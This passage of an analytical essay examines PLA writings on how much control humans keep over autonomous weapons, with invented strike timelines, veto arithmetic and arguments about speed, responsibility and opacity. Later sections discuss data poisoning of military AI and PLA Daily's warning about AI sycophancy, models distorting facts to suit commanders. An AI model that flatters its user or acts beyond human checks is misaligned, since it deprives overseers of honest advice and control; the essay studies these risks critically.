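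They add that more control isn't always better. When a reconnaissance drone finds targets for a ground unit with long-range weapons, the unit should receive the images while a control station in the rear flies the drone, because flying it would distract the unit. This is sensible, but it means that the people firing can't turn the drone round for a second look. If an army used the same arrangement for an armed drone, the officer closest to the fight could watch a strike without being able to stop it.

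Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 article covers what should happen when the link is cut, and nor do CNA's summaries of the two articles from 2022. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless someone stops it. Jamming the link therefore leaves the second kind acting unsupervised, unless the order includes a rule for that case. The rule might be to break off, to circle until the link returns, or to attack only targets that a person has already confirmed. Each option has a drawback. If the drones break off, an enemy can stop an attack with a jammer, and if they carry on, nobody can recall them, which also matters for China's position in treaty talks.

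Iida (2022) finds that PLA writers expect people to withdraw from the front. If that happens, supervisors will depend even more on the communications link to their machines. Limits on time and area are more reliable than a veto in this case, because a drone can apply them with its own clock and map even if the link fails.

The table shows what each text specifies. The columns for Yan and Xiao follow CNA's summaries.

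| | Hao and colleagues, 2021 | Yan and colleagues, 2022 | Xiao, 2022 | Zhao and Lü, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What humans authorise beforehand | Whether, when and how to strike | Not specified | When and how to use the systems | The task |
| Limits on the machine | A mission area, for one type of attack | Not specified | Algorithms that respect the laws of war | Start, end and constraints in between |
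| What the supervisor sees | A visual display of the plan | Three-dimensional displays, virtual reality | The system's performance | Suggested plans |
| How the supervisor steps in | "Managing" a missile after launch, over a two-way data link | Changing direction, targets or speed | Intervening and reassigning | Confirming key events, with one of three levels of control |
| What happens if the link is cut | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

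### One strike under each position

A single strike can follow the four steps in PLA Daily's 2021 article, from finding the target to assessing the result. Suppose a drone finds an enemy mobile command post of three vehicles at minute zero. All the numbers are invented. The program needs 40 seconds to identify the vehicles and 30 more to plan a strike while the drone tracks them. A missile takes three minutes to arrive. The vehicles will stay in place for eight minutes, and after five minutes a bus will stop beside them.

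When the commander is in the loop, the plan appears on their screen at 1:10. They compare it with the drone's pictures and approve it at 3:10, so the missile will land at 6:10. The vehicles are still there at impact, but so is the bus, which arrived 70 seconds earlier. Somebody can divert the missile if it is a "managed" one and they are still watching, but approval at launch doesn't guarantee either condition. If the assessment finds that one vehicle has survived, the program needs approval again before it fires a second missile.

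With the operator on the loop, the program announces the strike at 1:10 and launches 30 seconds later because nobody objects. The missile lands at 4:40, before the bus arrives. The program then takes 30 seconds to assess the damage, finds one vehicle intact and announces a second strike at 5:10. By then the bus has arrived, and the operator has 30 seconds to notice it and stop the launch. The order should have specified whether the original permission covered a second strike.

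In the last case, suppose the commander sent a loitering weapon six hours earlier, which circles until it finds a target, set to destroy the command post anywhere in a marked area. The human is now out of the loop. The weapon identifies the vehicles at 0:40 and hits them 20 seconds later. If a second weapon arrives at 5:10 for the surviving vehicle, nobody will see the bus.

Speed made the first attack safer for the people on the bus, which is a fair point in favour of delegation. But speed helped only because the bus happened to come late. If the bus had been parked there from the beginning, the commander with two minutes to look at the pictures would have had the best chance of seeing it.

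All three versions arguably satisfy the rule that humans decide whether, when and how to strike. In the last version, the commander chose to destroy the post, within six hours, with a loitering weapon. Hao and colleagues describe such attacks, in which forces that have found or predicted a target's movements would send autonomous weapons to patrol an area and strike the target by themselves.

The article also describes a "lone wolf" attack, in which soldiers hide small drones or robots modelled on living creatures in an expected conflict area. Once the operation begins, the weapons choose a suitable time and place to approach the target. This is hard to reconcile with a human deciding "when", unless "when" means something as broad as which day. The central planning program can either act by itself under rules or show its plan to the commander, but the article doesn't explain in which cases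 it should do each.

### A crewed aircraft and its drones

Zhao and Lü's proposal places the supervisor in the battle itself. Both work at the National Defense University's joint operations college, and a Zhao Xiangang, possibly the same person, co-wrote the 2019 article on masters and partners. In PLA Daily in 2023, Zhao and Lü wrote that the uncrewed platform should be both a "partner", which suggests it has some say in decisions, and an extended "arm", which usually wouldn't.

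The crew of an aircraft that leads several drones have to fly it while also settling the formation's plan, assigning tasks and correcting mistakes. Zhao and Lü worry that doing all this by hand would overload the crew and throw the formation into disorder. They propose an assistant program that predicts threats, suggests new plans and shifts work between the crewed aircraft and the drones. The commander would concentrate on high-level decisions and on confirming key events. They cite as a model a foreign military's software, which lets one airborne commander manage several drones and alerts the commander when a mission reaches a key decision.

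A commander in this aircraft could occupy all three positions within a minute. When a drone dodges a missile without the commander's approval, the commander is out of the loop. When the program moves a search task from one drone to another while the commander watches and could object, the commander is on the loop. When the program reaches a key event and waits for the commander's answer, the commander is in the loop. The human's position therefore has to be determined for each type of action, because describing the whole formation as "on the loop" would leave out the other two positions.

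But Zhao and Lü don't list the key events. Releasing a weapon would be an obvious one, but the article doesn't require it to be included. The software that turns the commander's intent into instructions for the drones is another weak point. If it misinterprets the intent, the drones will carry out the wrong order without any malfunction, and the commander might be slow to notice because they know what the order was supposed to mean.

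The arrangement could also fail because of the commander's workload. If four drones each reach a key event once a minute, the commander has 15 seconds for each event. If flying the aircraft takes two-thirds of the commander's attention, that leaves the equivalent of five seconds.

### Does a supervisor with seconds to react still lead?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that Chinese writers expect AI to speed up the entire decision cycle, from collecting intelligence to deciding. The May 2020 article in PLA Daily adds that faster decisions on one side leave the opponent less time to react. The few seconds a supervisor has to act therefore depend partly on the speed of the enemy's machines, which PLA rules cannot limit.

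To use a veto, the supervisor has to notice the strike, understand it, decide and get the command through. Suppose this takes eight seconds and the system allows ten. The supervisor can then handle only one target at a time, so if three appear together, two will go unchecked.

Hurried checks are also unreliable. Suppose the system is right in 999 strikes out of 1,000, and a supervisor with a few seconds to decide catches 90 per cent of the wrong strikes but objects to 5 per cent of the right ones. Over 1,000 strikes, the supervisor will on average stop 0.9 wrong strikes and about 50 right ones, so fewer than one veto in fifty is justified. If some of the blocked shots were aimed at incoming missiles, the supervisor's superiors would soon order the vetoes to stop.

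With several minutes for each check, the supervisor might object to only 0.05 per cent of the right strikes, or about 0.5 in 1,000. Nearly two vetoes in three would then be justified. The hurried supervisor's vetoes would be justified about as often if the system were much worse, right only 900 times in 1,000. This complicates Yan and colleagues' expectation that reliability will bring about on-the-loop control, because the more reliable the system is, the less likely a hurried veto is to be right.

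A weak veto can matter even if the machine is wrong only once in 1,000 strikes in peacetime tests, because its errors in war may not be random. The 2020 author points out that breaking into and sabotaging enemy systems is normal in war, and that AI is fragile when somebody poisons its data. An enemy who learns how to fool the identification program can cause the same error repeatedly, and the peacetime error rate will no longer apply.

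A supervisor with only seconds to act can still stop the whole system, which doesn't require judging each target. A run of shots along an airliner's route would be reason enough. This is a real form of control, but stopping the system during a missile attack could lead to the loss of the ship, and many supervisors would hesitate.

So the supervisor has little control over any single strike, and people do most of their leading earlier, when somebody with time to think sets the limits. "Human-led" describes the operation fairly if the same commander set the limits and watches the result, but much less accurately if an engineer set them a year ago and a sergeant now holds the veto. These PLA texts don't distinguish between these cases.

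### Would any PLA writer remove the human altogether?

None of the writers discussed so far recommends removing people from command entirely. Li Minghai's statement about strategic decisions comes closest, but it is a forecast rather than a recommendation. The paper by Yan and colleagues has the most radical title, yet the commander it describes can still change the targets. The 2020 article describes a fully automated battlefield as a danger.

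Several writers, however, accept removing the human from an individual action. Yuan and colleagues would do so for the defensive tasks in their scheme. Hao and colleagues would do so for targets that are mobile, well hidden and exposed only briefly, provided a human has already decided on the strike.

Someone in the PLA may well have published a bolder argument. Lim counted 2,513 articles in PLA Daily in 2025 alone that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems, many times the size of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample. The War on the Rocks count of articles on the commander's final say also includes only those that affirm it, so it would exclude any that argued the opposite.

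## Why do PLA writers want machines to take fast tactical decisions?

A minority of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expect machines to replace people in war completely, because they think future fighting will be extremely fast and complex. Yuan and colleagues give much the same reason for letting a machine run a missile battery, but they keep strategic decisions for humans. So it isn't obvious which decisions the need for speed justifies giving to machines.

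### The case for delegation

No single PLA article discussed here sets out the whole case. Pieced together from several, it goes roughly like this:

1. The time available for a tactical decision is shrinking and will soon be less than a person needs.
2. The data that bear on the decision exceed what a commander's staff can read.
3. A swarm has too many members for people to steer each one.
4. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its commander.
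5. A decision that comes too late is worth very little.
6. So a machine on the spot should decide.

The fifth step comes from Dong Jianmin, who, in Iida's paraphrase, thinks that decisions that relied only on commanders would come late and be of little use.

The premise about data is probably true, but it only shows that a staff that can't read everything needs a machine to read and sort for it. Such a machine doesn't have to decide anything. The March 2021 article on precision strikes in PLA Daily claims that the American military found Osama bin Laden's trail by analysing big data. Even if that is right, the military needed a machine for the search, but the president could decide on the raid without one.

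Drone swarms are a stronger reason to let machines decide. Lan Shunzheng, a researcher at the Yuanwang think tank whom Iida cites, expects swarms to grow from dozens of drones to hundreds and sometimes thousands. Suppose 500 drones each need one steering decision every ten seconds, or 50 decisions a second in total. If an operator takes five seconds over each decision, the swarm needs 250 operators, more than any army would want to assign. But nearly all of these decisions are about where to fly, and one person can still choose what the whole swarm attacks. Machines need to make that choice too only if the swarm has to find targets that nobody knew about at launch.

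Jamming is also a problem. One Chinese writer in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample cites an attack by 13 drones on a Russian air base in Syria in December 2017, in which Russian troops took control of six of them electronically. A drone that takes no orders in flight is harder to take over this way. Other Chinese writers would rather protect the communications link. A commentary in *China National Defense Daily*, which Iida summarises, suggests using high-flying drones as communications relays for naval warfare, and Li Minghai expects the "cloud brain" network to reconfigure itself quickly after a cyberattack. A drone that loses contact could also return home unless its mission can't wait, so most of the argument for letting machines decide depends on time being short.

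### From three days to near real time

Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu wrote in PLA Daily (2021) on 18 May that decision cycles had shrunk from about three days in the Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq. They added that drones scouted and struck in near real time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and that war is entering an age of killing in seconds (秒杀).

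Li and colleagues give no source for any of this. The first four figures are for American-led wars. American accounts from the period contain some similar numbers, but those numbers don't all measure the same thing.

Three days is believable for 1991. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003), an article on an American military news site, reports that it could take a day or several days to bomb a newly discovered target, unless one of the day's few "free fire" bombers happened to spot it. In that case, the cycle presumably took minutes.

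The three-hour figure for Kosovo is harder to explain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) reports that targets took an average of 14 days to be approved, because more than a dozen nations had a vote. Some aircraft may have hit targets within three hours of a sighting. If that is what the figure means, it leaves out the much slower human decisions to approve targets.

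The ten-minute figure for Iraq looks like an American goal. General John Jumper, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* that the "kill chain" could fall to ten minutes or less. He meant the time from a sensor spotting the target to a shooter locking on to it, which doesn't include firing. The magazine's 2003 article uses the same term for six stages, from finding the target to assessing the damage, and still describes ten minutes as an Air Force goal. Some strikes probably did take ten minutes or less. In Aviation Week's *Kill chain timeline now down to 'single digit minutes'*, an Air Force colonel credits the single-digit time to experience in Iraq and to recent tests.

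The Nagorno-Karabakh figure is the time between scouting and striking when one aircraft does both. By that measure, the United States had reached near real time long before. The magazine reported in March 2003 that Predator drone operators could fire the aircraft's missiles in near real time, and that armed Predators had already made several successful attacks in Afghanistan, the war for which Li and colleagues give a figure of 19 minutes.

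So the PLA Daily series starts with the wait for a planned air attack and ends with the reaction time of an armed drone that is already overhead. It would fall much less steeply if it measured the same one throughout. Even so, war has almost certainly become faster. Breaking Defense reported General Mike Murray's claim that US Army experiments had cut the time from detecting a target to firing artillery at it to under 20 seconds. He thought tens of minutes had probably been acceptable against Iraq. But his figure comes from experiments rather than combat, and the PLA Daily series is too inconsistent to project into the future.

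The Americans saved the time through changes that did not require a machine to decide whether to attack. In one training flight, British Harrier pilots who had to follow spoken directions took about ten minutes to find their target. In a similar exercise, F-16 pilots with a rudimentary data link needed less than one. Arming the Predator meant it no longer had to wait for another aircraft to arrive. Major General Daniel Leaf, who took part in both flights, also wanted officers to clear targets and settle the rules of engagement before take-off. He added that no data link could produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft was 20 minutes away.

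The case for delegation could still become strong, even though the earlier time savings owed nothing to machine judgment, because the human share of the delay grows as everything else gets faster. Removing the commander saves 10 per cent of the time if the decision takes one minute of a ten-minute strike, but 40 per cent if it takes eight seconds of a 20-second strike.

The figures are also about attacks on ground targets, whereas Yuan and colleagues' best examples are defensive. In missile defence, the incoming weapon's flight time limits how long the defender has to decide, so the argument for speed doesn't depend on historical figures. The missile in the invented landing would take 83 seconds to travel 25 kilometres to the ship. A hypersonic missile at five times the speed of sound, or about 1,700 metres per second, would cover that distance in about 15 seconds. Some writers in Pollpeter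 and Kerrigan's sample expect AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. That might matter in network defence, where the attacker is also software. It would do little for a ship, because an interceptor takes far longer than a millisecond to leave its launcher.

Li and colleagues' article is a list of dangers, and they don't use their series to recommend delegation. They warn that the more autonomous a machine is, the greater the potential risk, because people can't explain or reliably predict what a learning system will do. They also distinguish between weapons that follow set rules, weapons that act on a commander's intent, and "deliberative" weapons that regulate the operation themselves in line with an overall concept. Speed is a good reason to let a rule-following weapon shoot down missiles, but a much weaker reason to want a deliberative one, since few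 operations need redesigning within seconds.

### Urgent does not mean tactical

"Machines take tactical and time-critical choices" is a reasonable summary of what many of these writers want, but it leaves unclear whether machines would take only choices that are both tactical and urgent, or any choice that is either. A choice can have one property without the other. For example, responding to a missile warning is urgent but strategic, and planning a battalion's supplies for next week is tactical but not urgent.

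| | Seconds or minutes to decide | Hours or days to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | *A warning of missiles heading for the capital.* If either property is enough, the machine decides, which contradicts the rule that humans keep strategic decisions. If it takes both, a human decides, however little time there is. | *Whether to end the war.* A human decides on either reading. |
| **Tactical** | *An anti-ship missile approaching a transport.* The machine decides on either reading. | *A battalion's supply plan.* If either property is enough, the machine decides, although nobody is in a hurry. If it takes both, a human decides. |

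The stricter reading is at least consistent, and it matches what Yuan and colleagues want at the strategic level. But anyone who wants a person to decide at that level must think that something matters more than deciding in time. Yuan and colleagues argue that slow human reactions cause failures of command in missile defence. If so, slow reactions would cause the worst failures when missiles are heading for the capital, with nuclear launch as the extreme case.

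The argument for using a machine to draw up a supply plan rests on skill rather than speed. A program may well be better than a tired captain at planning how to load trucks, but the captain has all evening to review the plan, so there is no need to skip the human check.

Urgency can push decisions up the chain of command as well as down to machines or junior officers. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that the speed of future battle may concentrate command at the political or strategic level and bypass the staff who would normally advise. An army reorganised around speed might therefore leave leaders at that level deciding tactical matters, which is almost the reverse of Yuan and colleagues' scheme.

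American military writers have suggested other ways to allocate decisions. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) call situational understanding the rarest command characteristic and want officers to learn how to work out where control should sit. Control of the supply plan should probably sit with the battalion. It is less clear who, if anyone, understands the situation when a missile is 15 seconds away.

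Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that a system can be autonomous in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. The missile warning system could detect the launch, calculate where the missiles will land and raise the alarm by itself, while a person decides how to respond. This uses the machine's speed where it helps most, though the person still has only minutes to decide.

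### Firing on a foreign ship

Some tactical decisions turn out to have strategic consequences. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat guards the edge of a blockade, and a frigate from a country outside the war approaches and points its fire-control radar at the boat. The boat's program classifies this as preparation for an attack and fires a missile. Firing one missile at one ship is a tactical action, but it may also bring a new country into the fighting, and Yuan and colleagues reserve the decision to start combat for humans.

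The acceptable error rate changes with the stakes. If the program is wrong in one encounter out of 1,000 and has 200 encounters a year, the chance of at least one wrong decision in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

A navy might accept that risk if a mistake would waste a missile, but accepting it would be reckless if the mistake could start a war. A scheme that assigns decisions by level of command doesn't distinguish these cases, because both involve the same program, boat and missile.

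In their PLA Daily article on risk, published on 7 May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei point out that uncrewed submarines, aircraft and network software blur the line between attack and defence, and between reconnaissance and strike. An opponent may mistake one of them for a direct attack. An unarmed drone that changes course to get a better picture of a harbour could therefore have a strategic effect, even without an armed clash.

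### A race that reaches the top

Xu and Yang worry more about competition between countries, which they describe as a prisoner's dilemma. An army that refuses to use unreliable AI risks falling behind a rival that accepts it, and an army that uses it can gain an advantage over a rival that refuses. Both therefore adopt systems that neither fully trusts, and they end up worse off than if both had held back.

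The dilemma arises because speed helps a side only if it is faster than its enemy. The Strategist's *China military watch*, from an Australian think tank, quotes Tang Jiaming in PLA Daily arguing that whichever side completes its decision cycle fastest can "strip the enemy of reaction time". But Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, notes that near-peer competitors can get similar technology, and asks whether the decision cycle is a helpful framework or a limiting one. If both sides cut a ten-minute decision to one minute, neither gains an advantage, and people on both sides have nine fewer minutes to reconsider.

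Xu and Yang write that countries with less time to react become much more inclined to strike first to avoid ending up on the defensive, which puts strategic stability at great risk. They add that uncrewed forces lower the threshold for going to war because they are cheap and keep casualties low.

Probably the most serious objection to dividing decisions by level is that fast machines at lower levels of command leave the humans at the top less time to decide. If one side's machines could hit missile silos and aircraft carriers within minutes of the first shot, the other side's leaders would have only those minutes for the decisions that nearly everybody in this debate wants humans to make. They would still have the final say, but they would have to decide in a hurry, possibly based on a machine's warning.

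The article is short and offers reasoning rather than evidence, but writers with quite different sympathies also link speed to striking first. One author in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample sees this as an advantage and calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Simonetti and Tripodi expect that leaders might find preemptive or preventive war appealing. Some other Chinese writers disagree. They compare the destructive power of AI-enabled weapons to that of nuclear war and think states will therefore restrain their use of these weapons. No two great powers have fought each other with such weapons, so there is little evidence to test either prediction.

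### Limits on what the machine may shoot at, where and when

Supporters of delegation can answer much of this by limiting what the machine is allowed to do. Yuan and colleagues emphasise air, missile and network defence, which partly limits the machine by target, since these tasks mostly involve things that are already attacking. A limit by area would let a ship's system fire only within a set distance of the fleet. Two other Chinese writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample would have humans choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, while the weapons carry out the reconnaissance, the strike and the damage assessment.

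None of these limits would reliably have stopped the patrol boat, because it was in its area and there was some evidence that it was under attack. A limit based on the phase of war might have stopped it. The boat would need permission to fire on a country's crewed ships until the leaders had declared that country hostile, and afterwards it could fire by itself inside the blockade. This fits the problem better than a limit by level, because the same shot may be strategic on the first day of a war and tactical on the tenth.

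The drawback of this rule is that the machine would have the least permission in peacetime, which is when a surprise attack comes and its crew has the least time to respond. It would help to combine the limits, so that the system has standing permission to shoot down missiles in every phase but needs approval to fire on ships until war begins. Shooting down a missile is much less likely to start a war than sinking a frigate, if the object on the radar really is a missile.

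An army's limits on itself don't remove the competitive pressure that Xu and Yang describe. One writer in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample wants a major power, which the writer doesn't name, to be the first to pledge internationally not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that holds back alone loses, so the pledge would work only if rivals followed it and their compliance could be checked.

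Another writer in the same sample rejects delegation almost entirely. This writer says that commanders at all levels should personally make decisions and issue combat orders, and that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". A military that follows this view must either accept that it will sometimes lose a ship because a person was slow, or give that person more time to decide.

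There are ways to gain time. On the same page as the decision-cycle figures, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao advise PLA Daily's readers to use decoys and camouflage, and to scatter after an attack before the enemy can complete its own decision cycle. AI can also help people detect danger sooner. Some of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expect this, but they value it mainly as a way to respond faster. The time could also be used for checks. If an airborne radar detected the missile at 100 kilometres instead of 25, the ship would have 333 seconds instead of 83, and its captain could spend some of the extra four minutes checking that the track wasn't an airliner.

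## Why do PLA writers keep the higher decisions for human commanders?

A commander choosing a landing beach usually has hours or days to decide, as does a government considering whether to end a war. These decisions therefore don't need a machine's speed, but that alone doesn't justify keeping them for people, since a program could also run for that long. PLA writers give several other reasons for preferring a human.

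Some of the PLA's arguments for keeping the higher decisions for human commanders would apply even to a program that planned campaigns better than any living general. These are that people decide wars, that only a person can answer for the result, and that war serves political aims. The other arguments concern faults in present machines, such as a lack of originality or reasoning that nobody can inspect. An army that relied only on this second group would have good reason to change its mind as the machines improved.

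### People decide wars

The oldest argument comes from Mao Zedong, who wrote in *On Protracted War* (1938) that weapons matter in war but that "it is people, not things, that are decisive". He was answering Chinese who thought Japan's better weapons had already settled the outcome. Judging by its title, Zhang Fengpo's November 2017 article, cited by 謝, seems to belong to the same tradition, since it is about the need for military intelligence to bring out the role of humans. In PLA Daily in 2021, Li Shihua and colleagues applied a similar idea to machines, writing that abilities to sense, decide and strike, built from data, models and algorithms, will embody the ultimate contest of human intelligence.

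Mao said that a badly armed side could outlast a well-armed one through organisation, morale and popular support, a claim that could have turned out to be false. The equivalent claim about AI, which is quite plausible, would be that two armies with identical programs would fight very differently depending on how well their people trained with the programs and noticed when the programs failed.

Mao's argument about people doesn't explain why commanders should keep the higher decisions. By "people" he meant the soldiers and the population behind them, and his argument had nothing to do with a general's right to approve a strike. The engineers who train a program are also people. If war becomes a contest of human intelligence built into machines, it could be fought between two teams of programmers, and the generals on both sides might have very little to do.

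No improvement in technology could disprove the premise that people rather than machines decide wars, mainly because it is so general. An officer who rejected it in an official newspaper would also be contradicting Mao, so its popularity is weak evidence of what officers think about the technology.

### Only a person can answer for the result

Lim quotes a 2025 PLA Daily article arguing that AI cannot settle who holds command authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?*, the New Year's Eve 2024 article, whose formula was "humans plan and AI executes", similarly argued that technology can neither reflect on its own actions nor take responsibility for its decisions.

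The argument is strongest when it concerns how responsibility affects the behavior of commanders and soldiers. A commander who could face a court martial has a reason to check the plan again, and soldiers may accept a dangerous order more readily from somebody who will have to answer for it. A program can't be punished, however accurate it becomes, so this argument applies to any AI of the kind that PLA writers have in mind.

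However, commanders already answer for many things they didn't personally decide. If a company shells the wrong village, the general above it may have to answer for its training and orders. So the argument shows that somebody must be responsible for the machine, but a general could accept that responsibility after setting the machine's limits, without approving any of its later actions. It supports "human-led" in the loosest sense and doesn't settle whether the human should be in the loop.

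Responsibility can also fall on someone who had no real control. *AI cannot provide a moral buffer in war decisions*, an article in The New Indian Express, reports a talk by Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army. He described a commander whose system recommends a strike within seconds. If the commander ignores the recommendation, the target may escape and superiors may ask why. If the commander follows it and it is wrong, the commander is still morally responsible, with no "moral buffer" from the system.

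In Shinghal's example, a sensor detects movement where only enemy troops should be, and the system recommends a strike without information that civilians are leaving through the same area. The commander has to pause and ask what information the system lacks. Shinghal therefore wants commanders to have enough awareness of the situation, enough time to decide, and the ability to override or abort. He also wants the law to specify which decisions an army may delegate.

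PLA writers insist on the commander's responsibility more often than they specify these conditions. Without them, making the human responsible could lead to worse decisions. An officer who wrongly rejects the machine's advice stands out, while one who accepts bad advice can say that most colleagues would have done the same. Many officers would therefore approve the machine's advice.

### Aims that are not in the data

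On 3 December 2026, PLA Daily published an article on how commanders' competence can meet the challenge of algorithms. It assigns fast calculation, pattern recognition and the processing of huge amounts of information to algorithms. It leaves people to understand complex situations, see into the nature of war, make value judgments and bear the ultimate responsibility. A machine might acquire the first two of these human skills. Making value judgments for a country is harder to classify as a skill, because it is partly a question of who has the right to make them.

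Two Western scholars, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, develop this point in more detail without drawing on Mao. Prothom Alo's *Study finds whether military can rely on AI for automation* summarises their argument, which first appeared in the journal *International Security*. They break a decision down into data, prediction, judgment and action, where judgment means deciding how best to act given one's goals and values. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and judgment more valuable.

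Suppose a program predicts that mining a strait would shorten a war by a month but carry a one-in-ten chance of drawing in a neutral country. Even if both numbers were exactly right, the government would still have to decide whether the month is worth the risk, and that depends on what it wants from the war.

Leaders could try to write down their aims beforehand and let the program apply them. This works fairly well for dividing missiles among targets, once someone has decided how much each target is worth. It would work less well for a whole war, because leaders often discover what they want only when they see the options and what they would have to give up for each, and they may want something different after the first heavy losses.

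A program could also learn to predict a leader's choices from past ones. Lindsay asks when people will automate judgment, and whether some parts of it can't be automated. But predicting a leader's choice doesn't give a program the right to make it. An aide who always guesses correctly still needs the leader's signature, although a busy leader may well start signing without reading.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory implies a somewhat different division of labour from the PLA's. In one of their examples, the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks have plenty of data on predictable traffic. War usually lacks both unbiased data and agreement about goals. Lindsay therefore expects AI to suit personnel systems, administration, logistics and repairs better than fighting that depends on creativity and interpretation. On this view, an army that assigned a street battle to machines because it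 was tactical, and supply planning to human staff because it was part of a campaign, would have roughly reversed the roles that suit each. Yuan and colleagues' exception for complex environments might prevent the first mistake, but their scheme doesn't make complexity the general principle for dividing decisions.

### Can a machine produce a stratagem?

According to The Week, the New Year's Eve article also argues that AI lacks self-awareness, works within boundaries that its algorithms set in advance, and often gives unoriginal answers, while a human commander can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses.

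A stratagem works only if the enemy doesn't expect it. A program that has learned from past campaigns will tend to propose what past commanders did. An enemy with a similar program could then use it to predict the PLA's next move and prepare for it. A human commander who does something unusual for a good reason would be harder to predict.

AlphaGo, the program that set off the debate, is a counterexample to the claim that software working within an algorithm can't be original. In March 2016, it won its second game against Lee Sedol after playing a move that no programmer had written into it and that several expert commentators at first took for a mistake. But Go has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and an agreed way to count the score, so the game doesn't show that software can surprise an enemy general.

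It is also fairer to compare the program's plan with the plan that the officer in the post would have produced. The argument's standard is a very good commander, but PLA leaders' complaint about the "five incapables" suggests that many of their officers fall short of that, and Lim adds that the purges have removed much of the most experienced leadership.

Some American officers and instructors have reached much the same conclusion as the PLA. Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf of the U.S. Army War College (2026) draw on many rounds of wargames to argue that AI is excellent at the "science of control", which includes processing data and speeding up staff work, but cannot master the "art of command". They also warn that machines may rush people into decisions with disastrous strategic results. This agreement makes it less likely that the Chinese position is only ideology. But a wargame tests only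 the models available at the time, so it is better evidence of AI's current limits than of permanent ones.

The human advantage could also shrink if commanders' own skills decline. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of command and control (C2) for the British Foreign Office, warns that relying too much on automated tools may reduce creativity and professional judgment. It says personnel should keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to carry on when systems degrade. An officer who has spent ten years choosing among three computer-drafted plans may find it hard to think of a fourth. An army that values its commanders' originality would therefore need to make them plan without the machine fairly often, which would use up some of the time the machine was meant to save.

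### Hidden errors and deliberate ones

According to The Week, PLA writers would leave final decisions to commanders partly to guard against errors that come from AI's "black-box nature", meaning that people can't follow how it reached its answer. A writer in PLA Daily argued on 5 November 2026 that AI has made the battlefield more transparent by widening what an army can see and speeding up its calculations, but that it has also embedded uncertainty less visibly in every stage of command rather than removing it.

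A simple calculation illustrates how this could happen. Suppose one program identifies vehicles, a second merges the reports, a third infers what the enemy intends and a fourth recommends a response. If each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

The commander sees one clear map and one recommended plan, and the screen may give no sign that something they are based on is wrong about one time in five. An old-fashioned map with blank areas would have shown where the staff was guessing.

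Giving the commander the final say may not solve this problem. A commander who can't follow the machine's reasoning can reject its plan on instinct but can't find the faulty step. Human intuition is also hard to inspect, although a staff can at least question a general about it. Better tools might remove much of the difficulty, and Shinghal wants the black box to become a "glass box". If engineers managed that, opacity would be a much weaker reason to keep decisions for commanders, and commanders could make better use of whatever authority they had.

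The risk of deception is harder to remove, because the enemy also improves. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned about poisoned data in 2020, and 張志威 recommends that Taiwan's navy exploit the same weakness. Writing in the navy's journal on changes in Chinese wargaming, he proposes developing ways to disrupt the PLA's AI by polluting its data and luring it with tactical decoys.

Decoys also fool people, and on most days a machine may be harder to fool than a tired officer. The Taiwanese article supports this view, warning that the PLA's decision systems can fill in missing parts of the picture and so defeat the concealment Taiwan's forces have relied on. But human commanders make more varied mistakes, while every copy of a program may share the same blind spot, so that a trick that works against one headquarters works against all of them at once.

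Xu and Yang describe another risk, which exists even without deception. When several sides deploy many AI systems on one battlefield, the systems make the environment more complicated, and conflicts between their interpretations make accidents more likely. Testing each system alone wouldn't reveal this risk. This is a reason to want a person who can assess all the systems together from the outside, though that person would also need information from other sources.

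### A machine that agrees with the general

These arguments depend on the commander being able to correct the machine. PLA Daily gave some reason to doubt this on 9 June 2026, when it warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to distort facts to suit their users. Liu reports that the author called sycophancy a "severe threat" as the military relied more on automated systems, and judged its dangers far greater in the military than in daily life.

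The author blames how developers train the models and the feedback people give them. Developers often train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so a model can learn to agree with its users. In a headquarters, such a model might distort an assessment or leave out alternatives to support a choice the commander had already made. The author expects this to make tactical and strategic miscalculations more likely as generative AI enters command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

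Suppose a commander thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will land in the north, and consults a program that answers such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the program independently picks the north, the chance rises to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

If the program always agrees with the commander, its answer adds no information and the chance is still 70 per cent. But a commander who can't tell that the program always agrees will act as if the chance were 90 per cent, and might leave the south almost undefended, which would be a worse decision than one made without the program.

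This means that having the machine advise and the human decide offers less protection than it seems to, because two opinions are better than one only if they are partly independent. It doesn't follow that the machine should decide. A staff could help by getting the program's assessment before the commander has expressed a view, or by using a second program to generate the opposite case. Training the models better might also reduce the problem, but training them on officers' ratings would probably bring it back.

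### Why the higher decisions in particular?

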